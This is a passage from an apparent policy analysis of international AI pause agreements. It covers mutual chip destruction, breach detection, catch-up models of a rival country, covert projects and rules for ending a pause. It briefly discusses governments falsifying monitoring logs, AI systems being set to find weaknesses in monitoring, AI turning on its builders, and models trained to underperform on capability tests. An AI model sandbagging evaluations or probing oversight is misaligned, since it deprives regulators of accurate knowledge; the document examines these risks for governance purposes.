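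Governments would compare more than their compute. A critic of the AI Futures Project suggests that China might destroy everyone's chips if its economy depended on them less than the American economy did. Leaders might also worry that an unstable president on the other side would threaten to destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Noticing a breach and acting in time

Nearly all of the world's chips would be in declared data centres, so the most dangerous breach would happen there. Forethought worries that an intelligence explosion might already be over if other countries took several days to notice it. A country planning one would tamper with the monitoring, start in secret and keep copying weights and methods to somewhere safe. It would also prepare to defend its own data centres and to destroy its rival's data centres as soon as anyone noticed.

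It could even set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work, but admits this is tricky because people who want to strengthen the monitoring have to study the same weaknesses.

Kokotajlo answers the worry about speed by noting that Plan A would publish logs of activity in the research data centres in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments could see dangerous work almost as soon as it began. With monthly audits, a company would have a month to misbehave between visits, and a few officials might mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. Real-time logs would help against a company that works in the open and hopes nobody objects, but much less against a government that has found a way to falsify them. A delay of several days would also matter less if some steps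 in AI research can't be hurried, since the explosion might then last for weeks.

Destroying the chips could also take too long. The country that broke the agreement might fly in troops to defend its data centres, disrupt its rival's military operations, and secretly disable the permission codes in advance. Forethought suggests banning each country from keeping forces near its own data centres or anywhere near the host country. That would help with the troops but not with the codes, which is a good reason to have both methods.

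### Whether a government would go through with it

Forethought worries most that a government able to destroy the chips would choose not to. Destroying them would certainly do enormous, immediate economic damage, while people would disagree about the danger from the other side's research. Presidents change, and public support for the slowdown might fade. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy. The other side might win if the government hesitated for even a few days.

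Kokotajlo agrees that the cost of destroying the compute would be huge but says that it should be, because countries would threaten to destroy each other's compute over tariffs if doing so were cheap. He wants governments to use destruction only as a last resort, to stop something even worse.

A simple inequality shows what this implies. Suppose continued research has a probability p of causing a disaster with a loss of L, destroying the chips would remove a fraction r of that probability, and the destruction itself would cost C. Then destroying the chips is worthwhile if:

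p > C / (r × L)

If destroying the chips would cost a tenth as much as a disaster and halve the danger, a government should destroy them when it thinks a disaster is more than 20% likely. If the economy comes to depend on AI so heavily that destroying them would cost three-tenths as much as a disaster, the threshold rises to 60%. The threat to destroy the chips therefore becomes less believable as they become more valuable.

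Kokotajlo accepts that it might fail in some cases. He imagines a new president who favours AI and, after some real advances in safety, lets American companies begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Other countries are only half convinced but unwilling to wreck the world economy. He thinks this would still be much better than having had no agreement, because people would have had years to study the problem and other countries would have acted if the risk had looked high enough. But a risk that looks low may not be low, and he says his group's biggest concern is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

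The value of this arrangement depends on how likely governments are to destroy the chips if the agreement fails. If the agreement has a 50% chance of failing and governments would destroy the chips in 80% of failures, there is a 10% chance of a race that uses all the accumulated compute. If they would destroy the chips in only 20% of failures, that chance is 40%.

To remove the hesitation, Forethought suggests that governments might eventually let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres after a violation, without human approval. That would also remove the last chance to catch a false alarm. If the system had a 1% chance each year of acting on a false alarm, it would have about a 10% chance of accidentally wrecking the world economy within ten years.

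The critic of the AI Futures Project, who calls Plan A only half a deal, says that here too it offers almost no response between a complaint and destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that could learn on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators find it alarming. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries ban it. The critic compares this to regular Cuban Missile Crises and points to the World Trade Organization, which has a system for settling disputes. Kokotajlo says countries could use ordinary pressure such as tariffs in less serious cases. In a written reply, one of the plan's authors invited suggestions for a better structure and argued that even a loose deal would improve on the current situation.

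### Factories, robots and other powers

Factories could replace destroyed chips far faster under Plan A than they could today. On Forethought's figures, the world's compute grows about fivefold in the year before 2033, reaching about 100 times its level before the deal. Factories would then be adding about 80 times the pre-deal stock each year, so if the deal broke down, they could produce the equivalent of that stock in less than five days. At the 2040 rate, this would take about two and a half hours. Even if a shortage of buildings and power made replacement take a hundred times as long, destroying only the data centres would achieve little.

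Governments would therefore have to destroy the factories too, and then the robots that could rebuild the factories. Plan A puts both in special economic zones that the rival can easily destroy. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying the vast majority of the physical economy, and doubts that either government would do so.

The plan also limits the growth of robot and compute production to fourfold a year. This limit is fairly weak, since production could still be 64 times as large after three years. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, notes that limiting robots would help to prevent rapid rebuilding. The reviewer isn't sure whether the robot limit adds much to the provisions for bombing robots or having them destroy themselves, or how reliable those provisions are. The reviewer considers rebuilding a small concern when the deal begins, and would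 introduce the robot limit a year or two later.

More than two powers would eventually be involved, because other countries hold 45% of the compute in 2040. In Forethought's example, if European companies caught up, some of their data centres might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe might also start an intelligence explosion together. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM* quotes a similar objection, that MAIM involves several competing actors, unlike Cold War deterrence.

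Kokotajlo expects complicated negotiations over how to make new compute removable. He would want the major powers, but not North Korea, to be able to destroy it. Engineers might design chips that need codes from several countries at once to run, so the United States would not have to rely on China. But any one of those countries could then shut the chips down by withholding its code.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

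The arrangement's name recalls mutually assured destruction, in which fear of retaliation stops either superpower from launching nuclear weapons first. Under Plan A, the first attack is the punishment for breaking the agreement. Fear of retaliation therefore protects the country that cheated, because a country that fears losing its own data centres has a reason not to punish it.

Nuclear deterrence also benefits from a clear signal, because radar can detect missiles and each side knows that the other can detect them. The AI Futures Project's critic asks readers to imagine that the only sign of a launch was a panel of experts who often disagree agreeing that one might have happened. Governments would have similarly unclear evidence about a suspicious training run.

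Nuclear forces are also built to survive an attack and strike back, whereas the new data centres would be valuable and deliberately exposed. Friedman argues that a country afraid of losing its data centres might run them at full speed while it still could, or attack first, and that a false alarm might prompt it to do either.

Governments have much more reason to fear their own AI systems than their own nuclear weapons, and that fear is a reason for restraint. Kokotajlo argues in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a country's own bombs are extremely unlikely to explode by accident, and that a president couldn't easily use them to become a dictator. He thinks that under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. A leader who believed this would be more willing to sacrifice data centres to stop a race. The deal depends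 on both governments continuing to believe it.

### What removal does not restore

Removing the chips would leave in place the methods developed during the slowdown. If those methods had become ten times as efficient, China's reserve of 8 units could do as much as America's 80 units did before the deal, and the American reserve could do ten times as much as that. A race would then be faster than one at the start of the deal, but far slower than one with all the chips of 2040.

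Weights would also survive if someone copied them in time, and the reserves could run models too large to train on them. The two countries might also agree to preserve some weights by adding models with safer but less efficient designs to the protected reserve, along with chips that can run only those models.

China would also keep what it had learned. Forethought expects that China would have caught up with the best methods, and most likely with the best chip technology, and would still have its industrial advantage. The reserve would return China's share of compute to 8%, but the United States would not regain the rest of its lead.

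Safety research would last too. Published results, auditors' experience and knowledge of how earlier models failed would all remain useful in a race if developers took the time to use them.

### Milder ways to limit or withhold compute

Governments could avoid much of this by building less. Forethought's alternative is to keep the stock of chips fixed while methods advance, which Kokotajlo calls very reasonable. Letting the stock grow to a limit would be a compromise. Under the fivefold rule used earlier, if the stock grew tenfold and nobody destroyed any of it, a restart would be five times faster instead of 625 times faster. It seems sensible to let the stock grow only by as much as governments would really be willing to destroy.

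Engineers might also restrict chips to serving customers. The 80,000 Hours list of technologies worth developing now includes kits for converting data centres so that they can only run finished models. These would let a company keep its business while making it harder to train a new model. But an AI system that does research is also a finished model, so a converted data centre could still run many AI researchers unless something else prevented it. The owner might also find a way to undo the conversion after the agreement broke down. Chips with one model's weights built in would be safer, because nobody could load a more dangerous model, but they would be of little use once that model was out of date.

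A rule about how companies use their chips is easier to introduce. Kokotajlo tentatively suggests that American companies spend 80% of their compute on customers and 20% on research and training, which he guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50%. But the rule wouldn't change the chips, so when it ended, a company could stop serving customers and have five times as much compute for research and training the same day.

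A treaty could instead set conditions for leaving. *Article XV*, part of a draft treaty on superintelligence, would require a departing country to place its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under approved control or permanently disable them. Other countries could still act against it later if there were credible evidence that it was trying to develop superintelligence. These terms might work for a country that wanted to leave without starting a conflict, but a country that had decided to race to superintelligence would ignore them, and others might then have to attack data centres on its territory.

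The permission codes from Plan A might be useful without the foreign data centres. Withholding a code doesn't destroy anything, so a government would hesitate less to do it. It could also stop a tenth of the chips for a week before stopping them all, which would provide some of the intermediate steps that Plan A lacks. But a government would be tempted to use such an easy threat in a trade dispute, and if the other side had secretly disabled the codes, there would be no second method to fall back on.

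Friedman would begin with much smaller commitments, including limited inspections, concessions that either side could reverse, outside help with disputes and a waiting period before withdrawal. Such an agreement would leave less to destroy if it failed, but it would also slow AI less in the meantime.

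## Allowing for rivals who keep developing or break the rules

A country that pauses alone has to expect its rivals to continue, and one that pauses under an agreement has to consider that other countries may not join or may cheat. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects will otherwise pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from any of them.

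How long the leader can pause depends partly on how much the follower relies on the leader's work. If Chinese companies would keep the same pace whatever American companies did, a six-month American lead would allow a six-month pause. If they depend on American work, they would slow down when it stopped, and the pause could last longer.

### What followers take from the leader

American companies now use more than half of their compute for training by trial and error, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can pick up many of the resulting skills much more cheaply through distillation. In one test, a small DeepSeek model's mathematics score rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it learned from 800,000 examples generated by the company's best model.

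In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, tried to work out how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. The author calls the benefit of following American companies "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Besides distilling models, Chinese companies can use methods American companies have already shown to work, read blog posts about promising techniques, and buy the same training exercises months later for much less. Spies can also steal secrets or weights.

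The article estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The second estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, which first compared the two countries' compute. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese companies, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. The institute then used the limited evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments, to estimate that copying shortens this lead by about 6.5 months.

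The 13-month figure is plausible. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold, so a 16-fold advantage equals a little over 13 months of growth. The 6.5 months that remain after copying are also close to the average gap of about seven months that Epoch AI found. But evidence on distillation is scarce, and other estimates of its effect vary considerably.

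Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article gives a personal estimate that this adds about two months to the American lead, but the headline figures don't include it.

The gap also changes. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might widen to nine months because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent chips abroad and to copy American models.

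ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would shorten their lead but probably not eliminate it. If a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead, each halving of American compute shortens that lead by a little over three months. A rule that only delays the release of new models might not shorten the lead at all, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer to copy them. But it wouldn't slow progress inside the American companies, so it isn't really a pause.

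Copying models may become harder whether or not anyone pauses. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. The safeguards hide a model's reasoning, but customers can still see the code it writes and many of the actions it takes. Coding, the skill that matters most for automated AI research, may therefore be among the hardest skills to protect from copying.

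If the safeguards work, the United States gets a longer lead, but its rivals also lose less when it pauses development. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reported in August that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, had banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he thought copying would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make overtaking the leader difficult. If other Chinese companies followed his example, they might fall further behind at first but would be better able to keep making progress during an American pause.

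### How long one country can halt

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends his model of a single AI company to two countries, a leader and a follower:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better models. The last term is diffusion, which covers everything the follower learns from the leader. δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, which is 10.6% in Gan's main example. If the gap starts at 100 points, diffusion closes about 11 points in the first month. Once the gap is down to 20 points, diffusion closes only about two a month, and most of the follower's progress comes from its own research.

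Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. In a simpler version, the follower's own research has a constant speed a, and G is the gap when the leader stops:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

A six-month lead takes 12 months to close only if diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the start (81% in the full model). The share would have to be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. The model's estimate of how much the follower copies therefore comes from two guesses about timing, and nobody has measured that amount directly.

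The inferred follower may be too weak to represent China. Its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which the leader could match with 1.7% of its compute under Gan's square-root assumption. ChinaTalk's ratio of 16 to 1 would give Chinese companies about 6% of the leader's compute, and so a quarter of its research speed. In the closest case Gan tested, the follower has 27% of the leader's speed and catches up in 9.1 months.

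A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's main example, the leader stays ahead as long as it puts at least about 0.86% of its compute into capabilities research. But its lead may then become so short that it has almost no time to respond to the follower.

Some domestic rules could even make the world less safe if the rival keeps racing. The next table shows the chance of a catastrophe in either country, assuming that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The first column of figures assumes that whoever finishes first removes the danger from the other country's AI, for example by intervening to stop it. The second assumes that both countries continue until they have built AI that outperforms top experts.

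| What the leader does | First to finish ends the danger | Both continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Gives capabilities research 5% of compute and safety research 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a limit | 97% | 99% |

The last two rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower can then build equally capable models. This is a serious objection to adopting a risk limit alone, although the AI Futures Project prefers risk limits to fixed shares of compute. In the last column, no policy helps much, because the leader's restraint doesn't make the follower's AI safe.

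The follower might choose to pause too, but there is little sign of that yet. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* notes that China Daily, a state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a bid for profit. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

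### Why a mutual pause becomes harder to defend

If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could close it. In Gan's main example, compute keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that secretly restarts after two years has 16 times as many chips as it had at the start and does research four times as fast. The next table also shows how much monitoring is needed to deter a secret restart, measured as the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret project.

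| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Discovery rate needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 |

Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later, because the follower would already have overtaken the leader. Gan therefore suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection over time.

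Faster detection costs more, and at some point the countries may no longer want to pay for it. To find that point, Gan assigns values to four outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. When inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the open race. If p is the chance that inspectors catch a secret project in time, cheating doesn't pay when:

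p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

So p has to be at least 32%. To keep it there, inspectors have to monitor more as the catch-up time shrinks. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the required spending reaches 1.5 when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the model no longer supports voluntary cooperation.

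A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes. A government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping detection. Catching nine cheats in ten would require about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for, even at the start.

An agreement lasts longer if it is worth more or costs less. If both countries do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer, and Gan estimates that cooperation is supportable until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36 months remains that the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. If a leader needs two months to restart after discovering a secret project,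 cooperation is supportable only until month 10.9, instead of month 18.9.

### How far to trust the dates

The follower's shrinking catch-up time comes from the model's equations, but the dates also depend on inputs that Gan chose. He assumed the growth of compute, the square-root rule, the cost of monitoring and the value of each outcome, and he had no evidence for some of these values. He also assumed that the follower would have 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader, however long the pause had lasted. If that response time also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end in month 12.4.

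In Gan's tests, the date depended most on how fast compute grows and on the cost of monitoring. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The date barely changes if AI takes twice as long to advance from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts.

Whether cooperation lasts also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. Gan's example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race, but his simulation of the race gives 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart in response isn't believable. Cooperation can then be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly. If development at full speed carries a 25% risk, the countries gain so little by cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.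 Taken literally, cooperation in the model requires governments to fear a race enough to pay for inspections but not so much that they would refuse to join one.

It also treats being overtaken by the follower as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. If finishing first is all that matters, the follower gains nothing by cheating, and the shrinking time it needs to catch up matters much less.

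Rivals with similar resources have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has the same compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the monitoring cost Gan assumes. With half the leader's compute and no copying, it catches up in six months, which is still too fast for an agreement. In the Plan A scenario, China's compute rises from a tenth of America's to more than half, so the two countries would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

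However, compute grows much more slowly during the five-year pause at the end of that scenario. If it grew by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of four, with everything else as in Gan's main example, cooperation would remain supportable under his equations for about 65 months, slightly longer than the planned pause.

### What published methods would do to the time available

Gan's model doesn't treat progress in methods separately from growth in compute. Countries that obey his agreement do no capabilities research. If a pause let that research continue and companies published it, a follower that broke the agreement could use the new methods on all the chips it had accumulated.

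The next table roughly accounts for this by counting better methods as extra compute in Gan's equation for the follower's own research. It leaves diffusion and the cost of monitoring as he set them. The 1.7-fold rate is half the threefold rate on a logarithmic scale.

| What grows during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after two years | Cooperation supportable until |
|---|---|---|---|
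| Compute only (Gan's main example) | 12 months | 5.7 months | Month 19 |
| Compute, and methods by 1.7 times a year | 11 months | 3.8 months | Month 12 |
| Compute, and methods by 3 times a year | 10 months | 2.4 months | Month 9 |
| Methods only, by 3 times a year | 13 months | 7.1 months | Month 25 |
| Neither | 15 months | 15 months | The pause ends |

Published methods could therefore halve how long an agreement holds. Freezing chips would help, but the follower's catch-up time would still shrink if methods kept improving quickly. It would stop shrinking only if neither chips nor methods improved.

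Publication would probably speed up diffusion as well, because the follower could learn more from the leader's work. In the simpler version of Gan's model, doubling the rate of diffusion cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. In the full model, halving diffusion added 2.9 months to the catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly the effect of hardware controls, added only 1.3 months. So a country with a lead may gain more time by protecting its methods than by slowing its rival's supply of chips.

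But openness may also make cheating easier to notice. If publishing research halved the cost of monitoring, cooperation could be sustained until about month 19 or 20, even if methods improved threefold a year. That is almost the same as in Gan's main example, which assumes no new methods. Nobody knows whether publication would reduce the cost that much, since a government could publish its ordinary research and still run a secret project.

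Any such saving might not last as methods improve. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) suggest in *Is a pause enforceable?* that any agreement may have a breakdown point, at which dangerous training runs become too small for governments to find.

### How large a covert project could be

The follower in Gan's model restarts with all of its country's chips, whereas a covert project would have only the chips it could hide. One of Plan A's authors gives a median estimate that a competently run Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. Another thinks the figure would be similar for an American project, though the group has studied that case less closely. These estimates are judgements, because no one has tried to hide chips from inspections as thorough as Plan A's.

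In one branch of the Plan A scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. Roughly half of the world's chips are doing AI research, so the visible projects have about 200 times as much compute for research. If the covert project had the full 0.5% of the world's chips, the visible projects would still have 100 times as much. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo also said he thinks smuggled chips would not let a covert project keep up with the visible ones.

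Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled into China make up about 3% of the world's stock, six times the 0.5% figure. But those chips are spread among many buyers, and a covert project would have to gather them, power them and hide them from the other side's inspectors, and possibly from its own government's.

If a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead, a 100-fold advantage gives a lead of about 22 months. A covert project with a hundredth of the visible projects' compute and all the published methods would therefore be nearly two years behind, as long as the visible projects continued at full speed. But the agreement is meant to slow those projects down, and during a halt lasting several years, an undetected project would have time to catch up.

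One Plan A author estimates a chance of about 20% that a covert project overtakes the agreement's members, or forces them to speed up because it is on course to overtake them. The same author considers a breakdown of the agreement a bigger danger, because the group estimates that it is about two and a half times as likely and the author expects its results to be only slightly less bad.

One member of the group thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI could automate AI development. A few hundred thousand hidden chips could then run many automated AI researchers, and a covert project would need few people who might reveal it. Plan A's agreement begins about a year before that point.

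Inspectors would have to find any covert project while it was still far behind. In the scenario, governments are confident by 2040 that none exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors and better ways to check what chips are doing. Until those tools exist, a government planning a long pause has to allow for a hidden rival that gets closer every month.

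## Lifting a pause without a sudden jump in capability

Even if nobody breaks a pause, governments still have to end it. By then, companies will own chips that they are barred from using for capabilities research, and they will know of methods that they have never tried at full scale. Some supporters of a pause would set no end date and lift it only once there was a global consensus to do so. Companies then couldn't prepare for a known date, but they would still have the chips and methods when the pause ended.

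A hypothetical example shows how much the rules for restarting matter. A company has 100,000 chips, uses half of them for capabilities research, and pauses for a year. Its number of chips doubles every six months, the growth rate in Gan's model, so it has 400,000 when it restarts. The last three columns show how many chips it would use for capabilities research under different rules.

| Months after the restart | All chips | Lift all limits at once | Return to the old path | Release in stages |
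|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 6 | 800,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 12 | 1,600,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |

If governments lift all limits at once, the company resumes with four times as many research chips as on the day it stopped. Under Gan's square-root rule, it works twice as fast. If its methods have also become three times as efficient, it works about 3.5 times as fast. This exit is easy to administer because nobody has to check what the company does afterwards. It also happens by default when a law expires or a court strikes it down.

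### Returning to the old path

Under the second rule, the company gets only the research compute that it would have had at the same stage without a pause. Gan calls this a replay. The share of compute it needs is:

share after the pause = share before the pause / growth in compute during the pause

If a company's compute quadruples every year, repeating its old path after a one-year pause takes one eighth of its compute, where it would have taken half without the pause. After a two-year pause, it takes one thirty-second. The share then stays constant because compute keeps growing at the old rate. On this path, the company reaches every level of capability later by exactly the length of the pause, and it never moves faster than it would have without one.

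This works only if methods did not improve during the pause. In Gan's model, capabilities research becomes more productive only when models become more capable, so a year without new models brings no new methods. If researchers did find better methods that tripled efficiency, the company would need only 1/24 of its compute, or about 4%, to repeat the old path. With one eighth of its compute, it would progress about 1.7 times as fast as it did on that path. A regulator would have to estimate the efficiency gain before setting the share, and published estimates of that gain vary widely.

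The rule also leaves the overhang from chips in place. The hypothetical company always has four times as many chips as at the same stage of its old path. If the rule lapsed three years after the restart, research compute could still quadruple immediately.

The next table uses Gan's results to compare this exit with a full release. It gives the chance of catastrophe for a 12-month pause near the start of his scenario. In the first column, safety research is as productive as he assumes, and the company moves its capabilities compute to safety during the pause.

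| What the company does | Safety research works | Safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Never pauses | 75% | 75% |
| Pauses, then uses half of all its chips for capabilities | 20% | 70% |
| Pauses, then returns to the old path | 15% | 76% |

The slower exit is better if safety research works, because the company learns more before it reaches each new level. If safety research achieves nothing, the slower exit only gives each dangerous model more time to do harm. The 76% follows from Gan's equations rather than from a case he reports. These figures all assume that the hazard from advancing is proportional to speed. If the hazard rises faster than speed does, the case for returning to the old path is stronger.

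### Safety research first, development afterwards

Gan also examines a more demanding policy, in which the company puts all its compute into safety research for a year. It then resumes development on the old path with one eighth of its compute and keeps the rest on safety research. Customers get no service until development finishes in month 30.

Gan asks whether this policy can keep risk within a cap of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies without delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. That would take about 17 of the 30 available months even if safety research got all the compute. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits. This policy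 needs at least 0.69 times the productivity he assumes, partly because some compute has to go to development.

At that lowest workable productivity of safety research, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 88% for developing at full speed, by Gan's equations. At full productivity, the risk is 2% under the policy and 75% at full speed.

Under this plan, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two. In a version where they lose less, the first 7.5 months go to safety research alone, and then capabilities get 21% of compute, safety 40% and customers 39%. Customers lose 4.1% over five years and the remaining risk is 8%, but this version stays within the cap only if safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes.

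These results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements described earlier, including the 75% risk at full speed. The group thought its proposed risk limits would cut that risk to about 40%. Gan worked out the productivity of safety research by treating those limits as a 12-month pause without compute growth. The group had offered its numbers only as an example and said it was highly uncertain. If full speed carried a 25% risk, and the hazards and the cap shrank in proportion, the 8% would fall to a little under 2%.

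The cap's success also depends on what researchers can learn from weak models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models advance, safety research has to be about 7% more productive than Gan assumes for the cap to work.

Safety research may also advance capabilities. The AI Futures Project's guess, mentioned earlier, implies that safety compute does so about a fifth as effectively as compute meant for capabilities. In that case, the year of safety research would advance capabilities at about 63% of the usual speed. After the restart, the company would advance about 1.5 times as fast as on its old path, even though it obeyed the rule exactly.

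### Why a late pause can raise the risk

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 12.8. That date applies only if safety research achieves nothing during the pause and the company then uses its full research share on all its new chips.

By month 12.8, the current model is more than nine times as dangerous as the first one, so a year-long pause adds about 0.27 to the total hazard, compared with 0.03 for the first model. Faster progress after the pause reduces the hazard by about the same amount, so a pause that starts any later does more harm than good. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, this break-even point moves to month 30.

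When safety research works, a pause can begin later and still lower the risk. In that case, a short pause followed by a return to the old path lowers the risk if it begins before about month 16, or slightly later if the freed compute goes to safety research.

Delaying a pause can be the best choice. Suppose the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and half of any early knowledge is lost by the end. Gan finds that a 12-month pause works best if it starts in month 9.2, leaving a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% if it starts immediately. The difference is small, and a government that aims for month 9 might miss it because nobody will know for certain when the 18 months began.

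### Releasing compute in stages

Under a staged release, research compute grows faster than normal until the company has used up the overhang. In the first table, the allowance doubles every three months, and the company is back to using half its chips after a year. Its research compute grows 16-fold in that year, instead of the usual fourfold. This is still a steep increase, but unlike a sudden jump, regulators can stop it if something goes wrong.

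The allowance has to grow faster than the stock of chips. If both double every six months, the company follows its old growth path and the backlog never shrinks. If the allowance doubles every four months instead, the backlog clears in two years. Governments could get the same result with a slower-growing allowance by limiting chip production after the restart. If the stock doubled only once a year, an allowance doubling every six months, the old rate, would also clear the backlog in two years.

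The stages don't delay the gains from better methods, because a company can use those methods on the first day with whatever chips it has. To offset a threefold gain in efficiency, the regulator in the example would have to start with about 17,000 research chips instead of 50,000.

A regulator could measure the models' capabilities directly instead of relying on such an estimate. The AI Futures Project wants governments to test companies' internal models and adjust the compute shares based on the results. It suggests a score that combines many benchmarks, including private ones that companies can't train for. If capability rose faster than planned for any reason, the regulator would delay the next stage. Companies might train models to do badly on the tests, but the group expects that auditors could detect this. Auditors could give a model extra training on AI research tasks to see what it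 can do, and have AI systems search the company's research records for attempts to hide the model's abilities.

The group's proposals for domestic rules also form a rough sequence for leaving a pause. A complete halt comes first, as a stopgap. Companies may then resume training with minimum shares set aside for customers and safety research, or with an age limit on the models they use for AI research. Limits on risk come last because they need the most preparation. Each stage gives regulators time to build the institutions for the next.

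### A training limit that has to fall

To keep a limit on training runs from loosening as methods improve, a regulator has to divide it by the gain in efficiency:

new limit = old limit / (yearly gain)^years

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and methods become three times as efficient each year. After three years, they are 27 times as efficient, so the limit must fall to about 3.7 × 10²³. The next table again assumes that an H100 chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

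| Years into the pause | Limit that keeps effective compute constant | Chips needed to reach it in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 2,600 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 860 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 290 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 95 |

At the 2025 price in MIRI's draft treaty, 2,600 chips cost about $80 million and 95 cost about $3 million. The original limit affects only large companies and governments, while the final one could affect a start-up, a university or a hospital group that wants its own model. By the usual rule for training compute (6 × parameters × word fragments), the final limit would stop anyone from training a model of 40 billion parameters on 2 trillion word fragments.

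Some of these projects would be dangerous, because someone with the newest methods could use 95 chips to match an old run of 10²⁵ operations. But many would use older methods or build specialised models, such as those that read medical scans. A regulator could exempt narrow models and require only registration for runs between the new limit and the old one. Officials would then have many more projects to examine, and would have to judge which methods each one used. If methods improved sixfold a year, the limit would fall to about 4.6 × 10²² operations after three years, which 12 chips could reach in three months. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep 16 chips without monitoring.

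If a government had lowered the limit to 3.7 × 10²³, ending the pause by restoring the original 10²⁵ would let companies increase the effective compute of their largest runs 27-fold at once. Even if the limit stayed at 3.7 × 10²³, better methods would let effective compute triple each year. Raising the limit slowly, as Rodriguez describes, would add to this growth. If the limit doubled each year, effective compute would grow sixfold annually.

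### Tying each step to a safety assessment

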